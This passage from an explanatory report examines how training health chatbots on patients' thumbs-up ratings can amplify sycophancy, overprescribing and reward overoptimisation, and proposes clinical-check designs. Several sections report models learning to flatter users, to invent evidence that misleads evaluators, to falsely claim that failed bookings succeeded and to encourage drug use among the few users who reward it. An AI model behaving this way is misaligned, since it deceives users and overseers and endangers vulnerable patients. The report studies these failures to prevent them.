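The result also depends on how often the model overprescribes before this training. If it does so in 10% of its answers, the same training raises the share to about 36%, not 83%. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) points out that if the model never gives an answer before training, it won't give it afterwards, whatever people prefer. Good earlier training therefore offers some protection. These figures describe the end point of ideal training, and a real run may stop well before it.

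*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) provides direct evidence that selection amplifies whatever the reward favours. It studied sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with a user at the expense of accuracy, using factual questions in which the user expresses a false belief or wrongly challenges the chatbot. For each question, a model wrote 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. Public reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions. Best-of-n selection made agreement more common on those questions as n grew, and less common on the others.

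The team also conjectures that this bias is strongest when the person who asked the question also rates the answer, because that person is likely to hold the belief behind the question. They have not tested this, but patients who give a health chatbot a thumbs-up are always rating answers to their own questions. A paid rater who reads the same conversation may not share the patient's mistake.

### Why more ratings don't remove a shared bias

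Random errors largely cancel out as ratings accumulate, but the effect of a widespread false belief, such as that colds need antibiotics, does not.

Suppose that 54% of all users prefer the worse of two answers. In a random sample of 100 users, there is about an 18% chance that a majority will prefer the better one. In a sample of 10,000, that chance practically disappears, so the larger sample only makes the company more confident in the wrong answer.

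Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, draw the same distinction for raters working under stress. If raters' states vary independently around a stable judgment, the effects of those states average out. If most raters share a similar state that affects their judgments in the same way, the effect remains even when they work separately. The paper proposes ways to look for this bias but does not measure it. Many patients presumably rate health answers while worried, so a common preference for reassurance could enter the data in the same way.

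Reward models tolerate random errors in their training labels well. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports 80% accuracy on a standard test when a quarter of the labels were randomly corrupted, and 72% when three quarters were. Accuracy fell to 53%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, only when all the labels were random. In the experiments by Aouad and colleagues, gains still followed the same pattern when about a third of 300,000 labels were wrong.

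Their formula also shows how slowly extra data pays off. The achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted KL divergence from the original model. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log M, so it raises the limit by only about 41%, and only if the model may also move further. The errors in these experiments were random by design. With a shared bias, the extra comparisons would bring the model closer to what users prefer, and that could be the worse answer.

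Even purely random ratings may do harm in practice. In the simple model, a correlation of 0 leaves quality unchanged, but a reward model trained on random labels still scores some answers higher than others. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) describes reward models trained on a public dataset in which some pairs of chosen and rejected answers were swapped at random. When half the pairs were swapped, the labels contained no information, but the scores still tended to rise with answer length. Training a health chatbot on such scores could make its answers longer and the important advice harder to find.

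Reward models can also add biases that the raters don't have. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that superficial features of an answer had an average correlation of +0.36 with the models' preferences and −0.12 with people's.

### What averaging hides

A reward model gives each answer a single score, so it has to combine the ratings of people who want different things. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proves that standard Bradley-Terry training does this by Borda count. This voting rule ranks each answer by how often people would choose it over a randomly drawn alternative, regardless of how much depends on each choice. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) shows that the result holds even with unlimited comparisons.

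In medicine, this can produce the wrong result even if every rating is correct. Suppose 100 people type the same words about a headache. One of them has a bleed around the brain but, like the woman in the example, doesn't mention that the pain came on suddenly. Later, knowing how things turned out, they all choose between an answer that suggests aspirin and one that sends them to hospital. The 99 with harmless headaches prefer the aspirin answer, because going to hospital would have wasted their evening. The one with the bleed prefers the hospital answer, because it would have saved her life. The reward model receives 99 preferences for the aspirin answer and one for the hospital answer. A doctor would weigh a possible death against 99 wasted evenings, or ask how quickly the pain began.

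Averaging also hides disagreement between groups. Raghunath and colleagues found that people without a degree favoured overprescribing by 72 to 28, while graduates opposed it by 64 to 36. If we treat these figures as choices between two equally likely answers, again with β = 0.1, a model trained only on the choices of people without a degree would overprescribe more than 99.9% of the time, and one trained only on graduates' choices would give the guideline advice 99.7% of the time. A model trained on the pooled choices would overprescribe to everyone about 83% of the time.

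Analysing the groups separately would reveal the disagreement, but training a separate model for each would be worse for patients with less education. They would almost always get the overprescribed treatment because people like them had preferred it.

### When further optimisation makes answers worse

In the simple model, selecting more strongly on a rating that correlates positively with quality always raises quality, but by less each time. In practice, quality often rises at first and then falls while the reward keeps climbing, which researchers call overoptimisation.

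Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the first careful measurements. Human labels were too expensive for the purpose, so a large reward model took the place of people and its scores defined true quality. Smaller reward models learned from its choices, and the team used them to select or train answers, taking the best of up to 60,000 in one test. True quality rose and then fell. For best-of-n, the curve was approximately

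quality gain = d(a − bd),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, and a and b are constants for a given reward model. Quality peaks at d = a/(2b).

Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were better in the training data, the reward model may keep rewarding length well after it stops helping. Random error in the reward model can't explain the fall because, as in the simple model, it makes selection less effective but never reverses its effect.

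*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example of how this can happen. A model has three possible answers with true quality 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and gives them with probabilities of 49%, 49% and 2%. The reward correctly ranks the first answer above the second, but wrongly ranks the third above both. The reward looks reliable on typical answers because the third seldom appears. If a program picks the answer with the highest reward from n answers, the results are as follows.

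| Number of answers | 1 | 4 | 16 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of choosing the worst answer | 2% | 8% | 28% | 87% |
| Average quality | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.47 |

A little selection by rating helps because it usually replaces a poor answer with a better one. More selection makes it more likely that the program will choose a bad answer with a high rating. In a health chatbot, this might be an unusually warm and confident reply that leaves out the warning signs. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) notes that how quickly selection finds such an answer depends on how often the original model produces it and how many answers the program draws.

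The correlation across ordinary answers is therefore a poor guide to what heavy optimisation will do. *Whether or Where?* (2026) examines how true quality changes with an answer's rank, especially among the highest-scoring answers. A company could do the same by asking clinicians to review the answers its reward model scores highest. Google's trial couldn't show the effect of heavy optimisation, because it compared ratings and clinical scores across ordinary conversations with chatbots that had not been trained on those ratings.

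Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) prove in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* that, for best-of-n and similar methods, true quality has at most one turning point as selection gets stronger. Quality can rise and then fall, but it can also improve throughout or decline from the start, as it does in the simple model when ρ is −0.2. The paper also gives a method for finding the best amount of selection, but it needs true quality scores for a sample of answers. For health advice, those scores have to come from someone other than the patients.

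A KL penalty limits the damage only in some circumstances. Gao and colleagues found that it had about the same effect on quality as stopping training early. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) show in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that its effect depends on how often the reward model makes extreme errors. If these errors are very rare, as in a normal distribution, a weaker penalty can still lead to large real gains. If they are more common, a model can earn an extremely high reward without improving, despite the penalty. Extreme errors appeared to be rare enough in the reward models they tested, but they warn that this might not be true of future reward sources.

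Better reward models help too. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance, and above that, more data improved them. They also calculated that collecting fresh labels during training should delay the decline, although *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training* (2026) cites later work in which the problem persists over repeated rounds. But all these remedies only make the reward model match its labellers more closely. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments leave out the difference between the labels and what people actually want. For a health chatbot, patients' mistaken beliefs about medicine are part of that difference, and collecting more of their ratings won't remove it.

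### Changing correlations and rare errors

The simple model holds ρ fixed, but with lay ratings it will probably fall as training removes the errors that patients can recognise. Suppose ρ is 0.1 in a first round of best-of-16 selection and −0.2 in a second, with the same spread of quality in both. The first round raises quality by 0.18 standard deviations and the second lowers it by 0.35, so the chatbot ends up worse than it started. A company that measured ρ only once, before training, would have expected both rounds to improve quality.

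Average quality is also the wrong measure if a few answers can kill. Suppose training makes 999 of every 1,000 answers slightly clearer, improving each by 0.2 standard deviations, and makes the remaining one dangerously wrong, lowering its quality by 10 standard deviations. The average still rises by 0.19 standard deviations, but over a million answers the chatbot would give 1,000 more people dangerous advice.

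## What happened when models were trained on user approval

In April 2025, OpenAI added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training of GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the resulting model within days. This involved a very large number of real users, but it wasn't a controlled experiment, so it can't show how much the ratings contributed to the problem that led to the withdrawal. Other researchers have tested parts of the process separately, mostly outside medicine.

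### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new model flattered its users, and according to OpenAI it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Late on Sunday the company changed the model's hidden instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began to restore an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

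The ratings were one of several changes, which also included work on fresher data and on memory, meaning what ChatGPT retains about a person from earlier chats. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. When rewards are combined in a weighted sum, adding a new signal reduces the relative influence of the old ones even if their weights stay the same. OpenAI also acknowledges that user feedback sometimes favours more agreeable answers.

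Before release, the model did well on most of OpenAI's offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of test questions, and users who received it in an A/B test liked it. The safety tests dealt mainly with malicious users but also covered high-stakes questions on subjects such as suicide and health. No test measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's published guidelines discourage it. Some expert testers reported that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive signals from users. The company later called this the wrong decision.

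The A/B test could not independently check the new reward, because both relied on users' approval. If users like flattery, training on their ratings produces more of it, and the added flattery then makes the model look better in an A/B test. The expert testers instead judged whether the model behaved as OpenAI intended, so their doubts deserved more weight than their small number suggested.

OpenAI did not disclose how much weight it gave the thumbs ratings, what the primary reward signal measured, or how many people took part in the A/B test. It did not say how much of the sycophancy came from the ratings rather than the other changes. It could have measured this by training the same model again without the ratings, but it reported no such comparison. It also didn't say whether the model's answers about health became less accurate.

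After the rollback, OpenAI promised to let problems with a model's personality, honesty or reliability block a launch even when A/B test results are good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests, rely more on hands-on testing and, for some models, ask volunteers to try them before release. It did not promise to stop using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward or to limit their weight.

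### How OpenAI chose the version it released

In *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) describe how the company chose which version of ChatGPT to release. Engineers made many candidate versions and kept the handful that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety. OpenAI then gave these to some of its users. The clear winner was a version that employees called HH. Users preferred its answers and were more likely to return to it each day, according to four employees. Because all the finalists had done well on the earlier tests, even a modest difference in user approval could decide which one OpenAI released.

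The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH prolonged conversations and praised the user too readily, but OpenAI gave more weight to the metrics. After the rollback, OpenAI's teams concluded that they had given too much weight in training to exchanges that users liked. This explanation ties the problem to user ratings more directly than OpenAI's own post does, but the article gives no measurements to support it.

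HH shows that people may return to a chatbot for reasons other than its usefulness. It stood out for bringing users back, but OpenAI had to withdraw it. An OpenAI spokesperson told the newspaper that the company pays attention to returning users because they show that ChatGPT is "useful enough to come back to".

Once everyone had access to HH, many users complained. One mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and the chatbot said it had potential. People in the A/B test had liked the same model, perhaps because flattery is pleasant in a single answer and becomes obvious only after many answers or when people compare theirs online. OpenAI could correct the mistake quickly because ordinary users could recognise it. If a health chatbot became too reassuring about chest pain, its users would have little reason to complain, and the company might not discover the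 problem for months.

The rollback left some of the problem in place. OpenAI returned to a version from late March, one of the updates that its chief executive, Sam Altman, called too sycophantic. Going back further would have lost improvements in mathematics, science and coding. GPT-5, released in August 2025, was less validating, and some users complained that it was cold. In October, the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer model wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5% before the end of the year.

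### How people rate a chatbot that agrees with them

OpenAI's explanation assumes that people rate agreement more highly than disagreement. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption. In one experiment, 800 paid participants each discussed a conflict from their own lives for eight rounds with one of two versions of GPT-4o, assigned at random. The researchers instructed one version to treat the user's actions as reasonable and justified, and the other to treat them as unreasonable and unjustified.

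Participants rated the agreeable version's answers 9% higher for quality, and their stated likelihood of using it again was 13% higher. They also trusted it more. However, they were about 25% more convinced afterwards that they had been in the right and about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. In another experiment, 804 people imagined themselves in a conflict taken from an online forum and read a chatbot's reply to it. The differences in rated quality and likelihood of reuse were again 9% and 13%.

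Participants described the two versions as objective or unbiased about equally often, so those who received flattery apparently didn't recognize it. Knowing that the advice comes from a machine doesn't seem to help either. In the version published in *Science* under the same title, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) added an experiment in which they told some people that a reply came from an AI and others that it came from a person. The stated source made no significant difference to how strongly the reply affected people's judgment of the conflict.

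The live experiment may overstate how much people prefer agreement, because the other chatbot was instructed to condemn the user rather than give balanced advice. Some of the gap may come from a dislike of unfair criticism. The conflicts were also ambiguous, and some participants may have been in the right.

Reinforcement learning can turn a 9% difference in ratings into a large change in behaviour. Given how much individual scores varied, a random rating of the agreeable version would be higher than a random rating of the other roughly 59% of the time. If a model initially gave two answers equally often and users chose the agreeable one 59% of the time, ideal training with β = 0.1 would raise that answer's share from 50% to about 97%.

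These ratings came from paid participants, and nobody trained a model on them. They also concerned personal conflicts, which often have no correct answer. A patient wants to recover as well as to be told she is right, so she may value disagreement more than someone describing a quarrel does. The findings probably apply best to health questions the patient already has a position on, such as whether she can stop taking a medicine.

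### Answers that became more convincing but not more correct

Two experiments from 2024 trained models on approval. They used small models that are now old, but they give more detailed measurements of the effects of training than OpenAI's account does.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained one model to answer questions about long passages and another to write computer programs. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, means training on a reward derived from people's ratings.) For each question, the first model chose between two answers and argued for its choice. The team trained it in two ways, using a reward model built either from evaluators' judgments of such arguments or from choices on Chatbot Arena, a public website where users ask their own questions and pick the better of two replies. An automatic test rewarded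 the second model for any program that passed two simple checks. In a pilot study, people had judged programs in much the same way.

Evaluators then judged the answers the models gave, before and after training, to 250 questions and 250 programming problems. They had three minutes for each answer and ten for each program, and they earned more when they judged correctly.

| | Questions, evaluators' reward | Questions, Chatbot Arena reward | Programs, automatic reward |
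|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in evaluators' approval | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| Evaluators' error rate, before and after | 42.9%, 58.5% | 40.8%, 48.2% | 31.3%, 45.7% |
| Wrong answers they accepted, before and after | 41.0%, 65.1% | 46.7%, 70.2% | up 18.3 points |

Training barely changed how often the models were correct, but it made their mistakes much harder to detect. In the first column, evaluators were wrong more than half the time. They reported that the model selected or invented evidence for wrong answers and made arguments that were consistent but false. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read, and some of its faulty programs passed every test the evaluators wrote.

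This is direct evidence that training on approval can make people's judgments less accurate, which was only an assumption in the earlier calculation with a falling ρ. The Chatbot Arena result is the most relevant to lay ratings because the reward came from the public's choices between answers to their own questions. However, the people who made the final judgments had too little time to read most passages in full. Patients can take longer, but few have a text that contains the right answer, and nobody pays them to find mistakes. If a health chatbot learned to select evidence for a mistaken diagnosis, most patients would probably have as much trouble recognizing the error as these evaluators did.

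### Harmful advice for the few who reward it

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a chatbot based on Llama 3 over several rounds, directly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by language models. In one setting, users of a therapy chatbot wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and gave a thumbs-up when it supported them. In another, the chatbot tried to book a ticket but the booking tool failed. Simulated users tended to penalise it for mentioning the error, so it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded.

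A chatbot trained on user approval learned to encourage drug use even when only 2% of users rewarded it for doing so. It encouraged those users, whom it could identify from their descriptions, and gave everyone else appropriate advice.

An invented example shows why training favours this behaviour. Suppose 98 of every 100 users give a thumbs-up only to sound advice, and the other 2 only to encouragement. A chatbot that gives everyone sound advice gets 98 thumbs-up, while one that encourages those 2 users instead gets all 100. The company's ratings improve slightly, but the two most vulnerable users receive dangerous advice.

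Paid raters create less of this risk because the model usually has no information about the person who will score its answer, but a user's messages often reveal what she wants to hear. If a patient writes that her last doctor refused to give her antibiotics for a cold, she has indicated which answer will earn a thumbs-up. The earlier calculation for the people interviewed in Bangalore was based on the assumption that a model trained on pooled ratings would treat everyone alike. A model that can infer a patient's beliefs from her messages might overprescribe mainly to patients who want a prescription, and its average answer would then look better than the answers those patients received.

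The team tried two remedies, with limited success. Adding conventional safety examples, up to three quarters of the training data, did little to stop the harmful behaviour. Filtering out harmful conversations with another language model before training often helped more. But in the booking setting, the chatbot stopped lying about bookings and began to discourage users from making them, which is harder to detect. Standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity often failed to detect the harmful behaviour. On these tests, the therapy chatbot that targeted 2% of users scored no differently than before training.

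The experiment used only simulated users, and the researchers decided in advance what those users would reward. It therefore shows what can happen if such users exist, but not how common they are. The Bangalore interviews suggest that patients who prefer inappropriate treatment are not rare, at least for some conditions. If a company also rewarded clinical accuracy, its model would have less incentive to target such patients, but the experiment doesn't show whether the behaviour would persist.

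### Whether a warmer tone is harmless

Users may reward warmth as well as agreement, as they did when Meta trained on hearts and its assistant became more cheerful. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026, first released in 2025), Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher tested how training for a warmer tone affects accuracy. They had a language model rewrite the replies in 1,617 real ChatGPT conversations to sound warmer while keeping the same content. They then fine-tuned five models on the rewritten replies and compared them with the original models.

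The warm models made more mistakes on all four sets of test questions. Their error rate rose by 8.6 percentage points on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions that the team reworded as questions about a relative. The average rise across the four sets was 7.4 points, but it reached 11.9 points when the user said they were sad and 11 points when the user suggested a wrong answer.

To check whether any fine-tuning would have caused the extra mistakes, the team trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, concise style. Those models made about as many mistakes as the originals, or fewer. With one exception, the warm models scored about as well as the originals on general tests of knowledge and mathematics, so a company that relied on such tests would probably miss the drop in accuracy.

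Only this experiment measured medical accuracy, but its training used no user ratings. For the result to apply to patients' ratings, patients would have to reward warmth, and training on their ratings would have to reduce accuracy as much as training on rewritten replies did. Patients probably do reward warmth. Tan and colleagues connect their findings to research in which patients' satisfaction often reflected the personal experience of care more than its technical quality. The loss of accuracy is less certain, because a company can reward warmth and accuracy at the same time. The experiment tested sadness, anger and happiness but not fear, which is presumably common among people with new symptoms.

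*ResidencyRL* (2026) describes a version of Gemini 3.5 Flash that researchers trained in simulated medical consultations. Automatic scores rose slightly for both safety (from 4.73 to 4.80) and style (from 3.99 to 4.13), and clinicians preferred the trained version in a blinded comparison of 97 cases. No real patients took part, so the result shows only that a model's communication can improve without making it less safe.

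### Where user feedback helps

In its account of the failed update, OpenAI still defends thumbs data as often useful, because "a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong". A review of BlenderBot 3 ratings provides some support for this, since crowdworkers agreed with slightly more of the dislikes than of the likes.

A thumbs-down may also be more informative than a thumbs-up because faults are uncommon. Suppose 100 of 1,000 rated answers contain a fault that users can recognise. Users give a thumbs-down to half of those and to 5% of the others, or 95 answers in total (50 + 45). An answer with a thumbs-down then has a 53% chance of containing such a fault, compared with 10% for all rated answers and about 5.5% for those with a thumbs-up. On these assumptions, a company would learn much more from reading the answers that users disliked than from imitating the ones they liked, but only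 about faults that users can recognise.

*Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* describes how Meta trained BlenderBot's successor on conversations and feedback from the public. People preferred it to the original, and it gave safer responses in difficult conversations. The developers tried to learn from helpful users and ignore those who wanted to provoke bad behaviour. That approach suits a chatbot whose main problem is malicious users, but it would be less effective in medicine, because a patient who sincerely believes that antibiotics cure colds looks like a helpful user.

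In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, approval rose and correctness barely changed, but people became much more likely to believe the wrong answers. A company that measured only approval and correctness would have counted this as an improvement without loss.

### The missing experiment with patients

No published experiment appears to have trained a health chatbot on real patients' ratings and then measured the clinical quality of its answers. Tan and colleagues collected patients' and clinicians' judgments but didn't use the ratings for training.

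The closest published work rewards a chatbot for how well a simulated patient understands the material, rather than for user approval. *Chatbot To Help Patients Understand Their Health* (2025) describes a small model that explains the notes patients receive when they leave hospital. During training, GPT-4o-mini played the patient and then answered questions about the note, and how well it answered determined the chatbot's reward. The chatbot's scores for medical content and conversation strategy rose, and its replies became shorter. Patients can enjoy an explanation without understanding it, so flattery is less likely to earn this reward than a thumbs-up. But a language model probably understands medical explanations more easily than most patients do.

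A direct test would be simple to design. A company could train two copies of the same model with the same clinical reward, add patients' ratings to the reward for only one of them, and have clinicians compare the answers without knowing which copy wrote them. The clinicians would need to review about 2,200 answers from each copy to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in unsafe answers from 5% to 7%. That would be a large study for a university, but OpenAI's physicians have already reviewed far more responses.

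## Combining patients' feedback with clinical checks

A company can train a chatbot on patients' feedback about the things they know and have clinicians judge the rest, as long as patients' approval can't make up for bad medical advice.

### What a lay user can report

The woman with the headache is the best judge of four things about the answer she got. The first is whether she understood it, although her reports of confusion are more reliable than her reports of understanding, because she can misread an answer and still think it was clear. She also knows whether it answered the question she meant to ask. She knows whether the advice fits her circumstances, for example if she lives two hours from a hospital or has nobody to look after her child, which a clinician reading the conversation can't know unless she typed it. Finally, she knows whether she finished reading with a plan, and what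 the plan is.

A patient doesn't know whether the chatbot's plan is right. That depends on whether the answer is correct, how long her condition can safely wait, and what the answer left out. Omissions are the hardest for her to detect because nothing in the answer shows that anything is missing, as DeLucia, Huang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Same Verdict, Different Reasons*. But she may well notice if the answer ignores something she typed, for example if she mentioned that she takes blood thinners and it recommends aspirin without referring to them.

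### Two studies of feedback as a signal

Researchers disagree about how much a model can learn from users' typed reactions. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, studied two public collections of chats and found that the reactions reveal a lot about users but are a noisy training signal. In long conversations, more than half of the later user messages contained feedback, nearly all of it negative. Praise was rare and sometimes came from users who had persuaded a model to do something harmful and were encouraging it to continue. A patient might similarly thank a chatbot she had persuaded to tell her how to use leftover antibiotics.

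The team then tested whether complaints help a model write better answers. GPT-4o-mini rewrote answers that users had complained about, once with the complaint and once from the original question alone. A reward model compared the two versions. In one of the collections, it preferred the version informed by the complaint 48% of the time when it was given the complaint, but only 19% when it was given just the original question. Training two small models on the informed versions instead of the uninformed ones raised their scores on a test of short questions in three of four comparisons, but lowered their scores on a harder test in all four.

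In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) argue that the automatic judges are at fault. They took good answers to 500 difficult questions, mostly about programming, mathematics and logic, and had a model plant an error in each answer, such as a missing detail or a reversed condition. The same model wrote a complaint explaining how to fix the error. A large and a small model then tried to improve the faulty answers, with and without the complaint. The team also ran the test on 1,000 real complaints from public chats.

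| Share of problems fixed | Without the complaint | With the complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Large model, planted errors | 86.3% | 95.6% |
| Small model, planted errors | 42.7% | 77.9% |
| Large model, real complaints | 70% | 89% |
| Small model, real complaints | 26% | 53% |

In some cases, only the version informed by the complaint had fixed the problem, so a competent judge should always prefer that version. For the large model's answers, a strong judge model chose it in 54.6% of these cases when the errors were planted and 34% when the complaints were real. For the small model's answers, the figures were 80.9% and 54%. Judges tended to miss the errors that the large model couldn't fix on its own, and to reward changes of style.

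Both studies found that automatic judges often rate answers written without the complaint higher, but they disagree about whether those ratings are right. The planted errors support Don-Yehiya and colleagues, because the correct answer was known and the judge still missed it almost half the time. Their evidence from real complaints is weaker, since a human annotator and the model agreed only slightly more than chance on whether an answer had fixed the problem. They also trained no model, so they haven't shown that training on complaints works. Liu and colleagues did train models, but used a model to score them.

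The studies also agree more than their titles suggest. Don-Yehiya and colleagues discarded all praise, then filtered out 52% of the complaints because they expressed personal wishes, such as wanting a vegan version of a recipe. Raw feedback can therefore be noisy even if the remaining complaints are valuable.

Neither study covers medicine specifically, where the results may be less favourable. The model that planted the errors also wrote the complaints about them, and these resemble a clinician's comments more than a patient's. A thumbs-down is closer to the weakest complaint the team tested, which said only that something was wrong. This complaint raised the large model's success from 86.3% to 89.7% and the small one's from 49.2% to 59.5%, but every answer in the experiment contained an error, whereas patients also complain about correct answers. For real complaints, success meant that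 the new answer did what the user wanted, so a chatbot that gave in to a demand for antibiotics would count as having fixed the problem.

### Three answers to a request for antibiotics

Suppose a man has had a cold for four days and asks which antibiotic to take. The chatbot writes three candidate answers, and the percentages show how users would react to each. All the figures are invented.

| Answer | Thumbs-up | "I know what to do next" |
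|---|---|---|
| Antibiotic: recommends five days of amoxicillin and wishes him a quick recovery | 80% | 90% |
| Curt: "Antibiotics are not indicated for viral upper respiratory infections." | 30% | 35% |
| Explained: says that antibiotics don't work on viruses, suggests paracetamol for his sore throat, and lists symptoms that need a doctor | 60% | 80% |

A clinician would reject the antibiotic answer and accept the other two, preferring the one with an explanation. If the company trains only on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the chatbot will learn to favor the antibiotic answer. The company can prevent this in at least four ways and still learn from users. No published study appears to have tested any of them on a health chatbot with real patients' ratings, so the case for each depends on reasoning and on evidence about its parts.

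### Asking about one property at a time

The simplest change is to replace the general thumbs-up or thumbs-down rating with specific questions. After an answer, the app asks whether users understood it, whether it took their situation into account, or whether they know what to do next. The company trains a separate reward model on the replies to each question, and leaves correctness, urgency and completeness to clinicians. This makes the ratings easier to interpret. A thumbs-down on the curt answer could mean users wanted antibiotics, but the 35% in the last column means most of them didn't know what to do.

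The main drawback of asking users several questions is that each question gets fewer replies. If users rate 6,000 of every million answers and the app rotates four questions to avoid annoying them, each question gets only 1,500 replies per million answers. At that rate, a small company would collect little data, but ChatGPT gives enough answers to collect a lot.

Asking users separate questions doesn't prevent a wrong answer from getting the highest ratings. The antibiotic answer scores highest on "I know what to do next" because it gives a definite plan, even though the plan is bad. Users' opinions of the treatment may also affect their replies to unrelated questions, as when people in Bangalore found the overprescribing chatbot more empathetic. Separate questions give a company more useful ratings, but the company still needs a rule for combining them with clinicians' judgments.

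### Setting a clinical threshold

One such rule is to let ratings rank only those answers that are clinically acceptable. During training, the chatbot writes several answers, and a clinical check scores each one. The company discards those below a threshold c and rewards the remaining answers according to users' ratings. In symbols, it looks for the answer y that maximises

L(y), subject to C(y) ≥ c,

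where L is the predicted lay rating and C the clinical score. Unlike in a weighted sum, approval can't make up for a poor clinical score, so the antibiotic answer drops out even if every user loves it. The ratings then favour the explained answer over the curt one, which is the right choice and one that a simple pass or fail from a clinician would not have made.

*ClinConsensus* (2026), a benchmark for Chinese medical models, already scores answers in a similar way. It covers 2,500 cases, 1,004 of them addressed to laypeople, with 30 criteria for each case. Physicians helped set a cutoff of ten criteria, and an answer that misses it gets no credit. The benchmark only evaluates models, but a company could use the same rule in a reward.

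Training produces millions of candidate answers, and checking them all by hand would be too expensive, so the company needs an automatic grader. The grader will miss some errors, and strong selection for user approval can favour the answers that contain them, as it can with any flawed reward. If 5% of the answers that pass contain a serious error and users like those best, the company would pick a faulty answer about 10% of the time when choosing between two passing answers, and 56% of the time when choosing among 16. A company that isn't sure of its clinical check should therefore optimise only lightly for approval, even among answers that pass.

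A threshold also treats every passing answer as equally good. If a curt answer and a more complete one both passed, and users slightly preferred the curt one, training would favour it. Raising the threshold reduces this problem, but every answer to a difficult question may then fail. The company needs a safe default for those cases, such as advice to speak to a pharmacist or doctor.

### Sending disliked answers to clinicians

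A company can also use thumbs-down ratings only to choose which answers a clinician reviews, not as training scores. The clinician reads the conversation and decides whether the answer was medically wrong, correct but badly expressed, or correct but unwelcome. She then writes a correction or a new criterion for the clinical check, and the company trains the chatbot on her judgment.

If users rated each of the three answers 100 times, the clinician would receive 130 thumbs-down: 70 for the curt answer, 40 for the explained one and 20 for the antibiotic one. The most harmful answer would attract the fewest complaints, but she needs to read only one of those 20 to recognise the error. The queue therefore works well for mistakes the chatbot makes often, provided that a few users object. She would also see the curt answer there and could improve it by adding a reason, since a one-sentence explanation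 changed many people's preferences in Bangalore.

Having clinicians read every complaint would be expensive. If ChatGPT collected 300,000 health ratings a week and a fifth were thumbs-down, reviewing those at three minutes each would take 3,000 hours a week, or 75 full-time clinicians. It would cost a company much less to group similar complaints and have clinicians read a sample from each group.

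The more serious weakness is that errors patients don't object to never enter the review queue. To find them, clinicians also have to read a random sample of answers, including those with a thumbs-up or no rating. If 1 answer in 200 is dangerous, finding one would take about ten hours of reading on average.

DeLucia and colleagues found that current models can't reliably pick out answers with omissions for clinicians to check. They tested three models as judges of whether answers to patients were complete. To catch 90% of the incomplete answers, clinicians would still have had to read at least 90% of all answers, so the models would have saved them almost no work.

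### Letting users choose only the wording

In the last design, clinicians approve the medical content before users see any answers. For a cold, they might approve three points: antibiotics don't work on viruses, paracetamol can ease a sore throat, and certain symptoms need a doctor. The chatbot writes many versions of the answer, and a check removes any that omit one of these points or add other medical advice, such as a recommendation to take amoxicillin. Users' ratings of the remaining versions determine which one the chatbot learns to prefer.

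Clinicians need to approve the content of the answer to each common question only once, and developers can then use millions of patient ratings to improve the wording. Nobody can approve an answer in advance for a patient who has four illnesses and takes nine medicines, so this design works best for common, simple questions.

Rewording an answer can change its medical meaning. "Antibiotics probably won't do much for you" makes roughly the same point as "antibiotics don't work on viruses", but may please users more because it leaves open the possibility that they could help. In the headache example, "it might be worth getting that checked" and "go to hospital now" both recommend seeing a doctor, but only the second conveys urgency. The clinical check therefore has to cover urgency and certainty as well as facts, and reject answers that put warning signs where users are unlikely to read them.

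Training a model on wording can also change the content of its other answers. For example, the models that Ibrahim and colleagues trained to sound warmer made more medical mistakes. A company can reduce this risk by storing the winning version and showing it to users instead of training on it, or by retesting the model's accuracy after training.

The four designs all depend on the clinical check, and they work better together than alone. Specific questions give cleaner ratings, fixed content suits common requests, a threshold can cover the remaining requests, and the queue reveals faults that the clinical check missed.

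### How clinicians' criteria become a score

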